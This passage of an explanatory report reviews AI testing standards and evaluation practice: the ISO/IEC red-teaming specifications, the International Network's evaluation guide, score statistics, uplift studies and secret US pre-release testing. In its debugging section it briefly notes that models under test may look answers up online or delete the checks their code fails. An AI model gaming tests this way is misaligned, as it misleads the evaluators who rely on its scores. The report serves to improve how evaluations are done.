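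This flexibility suits a hospital deciding whether to use one chatbot, but another hospital could follow the same four stages with different Blocks and get results that can't be compared with the first hospital's. The performance-based standards that NIST favoured in 2024 would still lack an agreed metric.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

The ISO/IEC series is further along, but its parts are at very different stages:

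| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published on 3 November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Final draft, 2026 |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Registered on 15 April 2025; still an approved work item in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of generative text systems | Approved work item; working group had prepared a draft by June 2026 |

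All four are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or isn't ready for a full international standard. This is close to NIST's 2024 suggestion to start with less prescriptive documents.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series of software testing standards, to AI. National bodies voted on the final draft between June and August 2025. Testers must follow the older series' processes and documentation rules, but they choose their tests according to risk. They list what could go wrong, estimate how bad and how likely each problem is, rank the problems, and decide what to do about each.

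One of the specification's examples is an AI system that can change its behaviour while in use. Suppose the triage chatbot learns from the nurses' corrections. A few impatient nurses might teach it to play down chest pain. The hospital ranks this risk near the top of its list because the error could lead to a death and seems fairly likely when nobody reviews the corrections. The suggested treatment is continuous testing, so the hospital might rerun its chest-pain cases after every update and stop any update that lowers the score. It would also need to add recent cases from time to time, because the old ones can't show whether the patients have changed.

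Part 2 also adds two levels of testing for AI. Data quality testing checks the data behind a model, for example whether it represents the people who will use the system. Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended setting. Both typically come after testers check the smallest pieces of code and before they connect the components. Some risks need no test, since an organisation can instead accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan.

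NIST defines "testing" more narrowly than this specification does, basing its definition on ISO's standards for conformity assessment. In part 2, testing is any set of activities that helps people discover or evaluate an item's properties, including reviewing a dataset without running anything. Sitting beside patients while they use the chatbot would therefore count as testing for ISO/IEC but not for NIST. NIST wants its framework to fit the ISO/IEC testing standards and match existing ISO/IEC definitions as closely as possible, so the committees will have to reconcile the two definitions.

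ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes part 3 as guidance on verifying and validating AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It covers AI systems in general, including simpler ones for which a mathematical proof may be practical.

Part 8 came from Singapore, which had also helped lead the International Network's trials. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the proposal for the project, cites the first two trials and describes current methods as fragmented. It promises consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, but rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. A single minimum would be hard to justify for both a recipe chatbot and a medical one. But without any minimum, companies that test with twenty prompts and twenty thousand could both claim to have followed the same specification.

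### Why red-teaming is hard to standardise

People still disagree about what red-teaming is, as NIST noted in its outline, and even the ISO/IEC drafts differ in scope. Part 7 covers all types of AI systems, whatever their technology, while part 8 covers only attacks through prompts, not methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* described the red-teaming in part 8 as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, which is close to what the proposal excludes. TechNet extends adversarial evaluation to simulations in which software learns to create the conditions most likely to make an autonomous vehicle or other machine fail.

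Even with a shared definition, red-teaming would be hard to repeat. ISO/IEC describes it as a dynamic process that relies on ingenuity, whereas benchmarking has a preset target. If a standard fixed the attacks, any team could repeat them, but developers could prepare for them and the exercise would become a benchmark. If the standard left the attacks open, as ARIA did, the result would depend on who was attacking and for how long, and a team could find no flaws in an unsafe system because it had run out of ideas.

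In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI and defences against them, focused on agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. The agency intends the vocabulary to serve as a common language for later standards.

ISO/IEC's proposed *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* would cover definitions, risks, objectives and routes of attack for red-teaming. It would also explain how to plan and carry out an exercise, report the findings and fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle. It is mostly a process standard and would not settle the hardest question, which is how much resistance to attack is enough. It could still be useful. If every report stated what access the attackers had, how long they worked and which attacks failed, a hospital could at least tell a thorough exercise from a cursory one. Part 8 builds on part 7, so a delay in agreeing on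 these basics could hold up both.

### European requirements

The European Union has asked for rigorous evaluations without waiting for the ISO/IEC series. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign its Code of Practice agree to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the test itself and isn't caused by a mistake in the method, such as the wrongly named file in the International Network's hacking puzzle. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have the separate task of writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act, on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A third body, ETSI, has a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a blog post from a company that sells red-teaming, reports that the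 standard requires security testing before release, expects operators to test again before deployment, and encourages the use of independent testers. But following a European standard gives a company the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act only once the European Commission has listed the standard for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal.

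## Evaluation guides and tests before release, 2026

NIST AI 800-2, a separate draft from CAISI, contains the practical advice missing from NIST's TEVV outline. It covers only automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and scores without a person judging each answer. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March.

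The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July 2026, a guide for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses. Its main source is the US draft, although the United States had not taken part in two of the Network's three trials.

### From objective to result

Suppose the hospital hires an outside tester to choose between three models for its triage chatbot. If the tester follows the two documents, the work goes roughly like this:

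1. State the objective. The tester writes down why the hospital wants the evaluation, which here is to pick one model out of three.
2. Define what to measure. "Medical ability" is too vague. The tester settles on "picks the right urgency level from a patient's own words" and notes that this leaves out asking good follow-up questions.
3. Choose a benchmark. The tester surveys the public ones, reads some of the questions, and rejects any benchmark that all three models find easy or have probably trained on.
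4. Fix the protocol, meaning the prompts, the settings, the number of runs and the scoring rules.
5. Elicit the capability. The tester adjusts prompts and settings until each model performs at the level that matters for the objective.
6. Run the evaluation, first on a few questions and then in full. The tester keeps every input and output, with the model version and settings.
7. Debug it. The tester reads transcripts, especially of failures, and reruns whatever a fault has affected.

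Debugging runs alongside the sixth step. Some faults come from the model, which may search for the answers online or delete the checks that its code fails. Others come from the company that hosts the model. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The Network advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

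The Network also wants testers to justify any use of automated marking. Testers who automate tend to measure what software can mark easily, which may not be what they set out to measure. The Network recommends checking the automated grader against human graders on a representative sample. Its own language trial supports this advice, since the automated grader missed about half of the unacceptable answers in one Japanese set.

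### The protocol and capability elicitation

Suppose a vendor advertises a triage model that picks the right urgency level 95% of the time in a set-up that the vendor adapted for it. On a standard set-up, the same model scores 70% and a rival scores 79%. A hospital that compared the rival's 79% with the advertised 95% would think the rival was much less accurate, even though it scores nine points higher under equal conditions.

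The Network recommends that testers always mark every model's answers in the same way, with the same criteria and graders, but choose how to get those answers according to the question. To find out whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, they should keep the prompt and settings fixed. To find out what each model can do, they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability. By this reasoning, neither the 95% nor the 70% is wrong, but testers should report the set-up with each figure.

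Capability elicitation is the Network's term for drawing out an ability that a trained model already has, so that the test measures it at the relevant level. NIST's draft calls this performance optimisation. The relevant level isn't always the highest. The hospital's tester, for example, shouldn't use an elaborate set-up that the vendor won't ship.

Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and too much can make it look stronger, because the tester ends up with prompts that suit only those particular questions. To prevent this, the Network recommends three separate sets of questions. The tester tries out ideas on two to five questions, tunes the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the benchmark, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. The percentages are only a starting point, since the number of questions in each set is what matters. The Network calls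 tuning on the questions reserved for the final run one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### What the Network left out

The guide does not cover red-teaming, expert assessment of specialised work, tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way), or studies of human uplift (how much a model helps people to do something). It also does not explain how to build a benchmark or interpret results, and it leaves agent-specific problems to other documents.

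These exclusions make the guide easier to agree on, but they include much of what NIST thought in 2024 might need more work. The guide can help the hospital measure how often a model picks the right urgency level, but not how the chatbot responds to someone trying to trick it or whether nurses work better with it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

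The Network also leaves open which steps a tester with little money should prioritise. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute has suggested that testers first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go further only if those detect something.

### How much a score can vary

If the three models score 84%, 81% and 79%, the hospital still needs to know whether the differences are meaningful. The third part of NIST's draft covers how to analyse and report results, and NIST discussed the statistics in detail in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do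 on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

Suppose a model answers each of 200 triage questions five times. It always gets 100 of them right, and it gets each of the other 100 right 40% of the time. Its average score is 70%.

If the hospital cares only about these 200 questions, random variation between runs is the only source of error. Each uncertain question has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on a single run, or 0.048 for the average of five. The 100 uncertain questions add up to 4.8, and the 100 certain ones add nothing. Dividing 4.8 by 200² gives the variance of the score, 0.00012. Its square root is about 0.011, so the standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, is about 1.1 percentage points.

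If the 200 questions are a sample from a much larger set, the result has a second source of error, because another 200 might have included more hard ones. The two success rates, 100% and 40%, are each 30 points from the average, which gives a variance between questions of 0.3² = 0.09. Luck between runs adds 0.024 on average, bringing the total to 0.114. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The 95% interval is then about 65% to 75%, compared with 68% to 72% for the fixed questions.

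The same arithmetic shows where extra effort pays off:

| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error, these questions | Standard error, wider set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 50 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 800 | 5 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 5 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |

Fifty runs almost eliminate the error for the fixed questions but barely improve the estimate for the wider set, which needs more questions. This is a problem for anyone who follows the Network's advice on elicitation with a small benchmark, because keeping a quarter of the 200 questions for the final run gives that run only 50 and doubles both errors.

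Both calculations also assume that the questions resemble a random sample from the wider set. If nurses wrote all of them in correctly spelled English, neither standard error accounts for how results might differ on patients' misspelled questions.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but used by few AI testers. In a simple version, each language model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal *a* − *d*. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which allows it to generalise from the questions tested to others like them.

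They tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the questions asked but not on the wider set, so a buyer who chooses the model with the higher benchmark score may not get better performance elsewhere.

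The method also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to change their answers between runs on the argument questions.

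The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Most mixed models assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which would fit the invented triage benchmark badly because its difficulties fall into two clumps. NIST notes that testers can check some of these assumptions, and that a failed check may reveal a problem with the benchmark.

### What accuracy misses

A second triage model might also score 70%, but get the same 140 questions right and the same 60 wrong on every run. The hospital could then find out what the 60 had in common and send patients with similar cases straight to a nurse. It couldn't do that with the first model, whose mistakes change from run to run.

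This distinction is central to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran the models as agents, gave them each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail. They also asked the agents how confident they were. They then used twelve measures to judge four qualities:

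- Consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when nothing has changed.
- Robustness: whether it copes when conditions change.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how bad its failures are.

Agents often coped with broken tools but failed when someone reworded a request. Most couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong, so a hospital couldn't rely on such an agent to call a nurse for tasks it couldn't handle. In a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers found this by checking transcripts, because the final scores didn't show it.

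They also compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The study covers few benchmarks and no models released in 2026, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. The customer-service benchmark had errors in its answer key, so some agents looked overconfident when they were right. Predictability improved for almost all of them once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

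The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network's guide, published four months after their comment, tells testers to run each question several times, but the number still depends on their budget.

### Measuring uplift and hiding the questions

NIST has since turned to one of the subjects that the Network left out. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801).

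Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define an uplift study as one that measures how access to AI changes what people can do, usually through a randomised controlled trial. The hospital could randomly assign nurses to sort patients with or without the chatbot. If the nurses are right 88% of the time alone and 91% of the time with the chatbot, the uplift is 3 percentage points. The chatbot's 93% score on the written cases would not have predicted this, because nurses may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Uplift also matters for dangerous knowledge, because a model that can answer an expert's exam questions may or may not help a beginner do anything. The study should compare what beginners can do with the model to what they can do with the internet alone.

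Another NIST programme deals with contamination. In July 2026 the agency launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which it tests volunteers' models on data that the developers never see. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tasks, all of which combine images and text:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
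| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | A detection cost function |

Organisations with suitable data can propose a task and receive careful measurements of how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with others on the same data. NIST publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model.

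TechNet had asked NIST for shared test sets, while Hugging Face had warned that questions lose their value once models train on them. AITE partly meets both concerns, because every model is tested on the same questions and none can train on them beforehand. But the Network recommends that outsiders be able to inspect the questions, and AITE doesn't allow this, so they have to trust NIST and the data's owners to find mistakes like those in the customer-service benchmark. The programme is also at an early stage, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that language tasks are planned for later.

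### Government testing before release

The American and British institutes carried out their first joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The developers provided access voluntarily, which governments can't count on from every developer. For example, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, so evaluators at that stage can warn users but can't delay the release.

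In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a test for the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the test works. National security officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If a model passes a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access to the model up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it.

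Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

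The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the pages were almost entirely blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved. In November the administration was still withholding information about the framework, according to The Information's article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

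There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of such a test secret. Developers could train on published hacking tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and attackers could learn from them. A secret threshold may also make it harder for a developer to keep a model's score just below the line. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible. UK AISI reports that the institute would still withhold sensitive datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with details of successful jailbreaks.

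These arguments support hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide who decides, what evidence counts, or how a developer can challenge a mistake. AITE already keeps its data secret while publishing its tasks, measures and results. The Protect Democracy lawyer quoted by Marcus argues that secret criteria make corruption and avoidable errors more likely.

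As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the benchmark stay classified but that federally funded research centres with security clearance check it. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which removes one conflict of interest. But they work for the agencies whose test they would be checking, so they are better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

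The conditions of a test need to be public even when the tasks aren't. Suppose an institute announces that a model broke into a simulated company network in every run. If the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, the result would show what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. If nobody was defending the network, the result wouldn't establish that the model would succeed against an alert security team. A mistake in the set-up might also have made the task easier by giving the model more access at the start than the testers intended. Readers could allow for these facts only if the institute disclosed them. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, a developer might never learn why the government had asked for its model.
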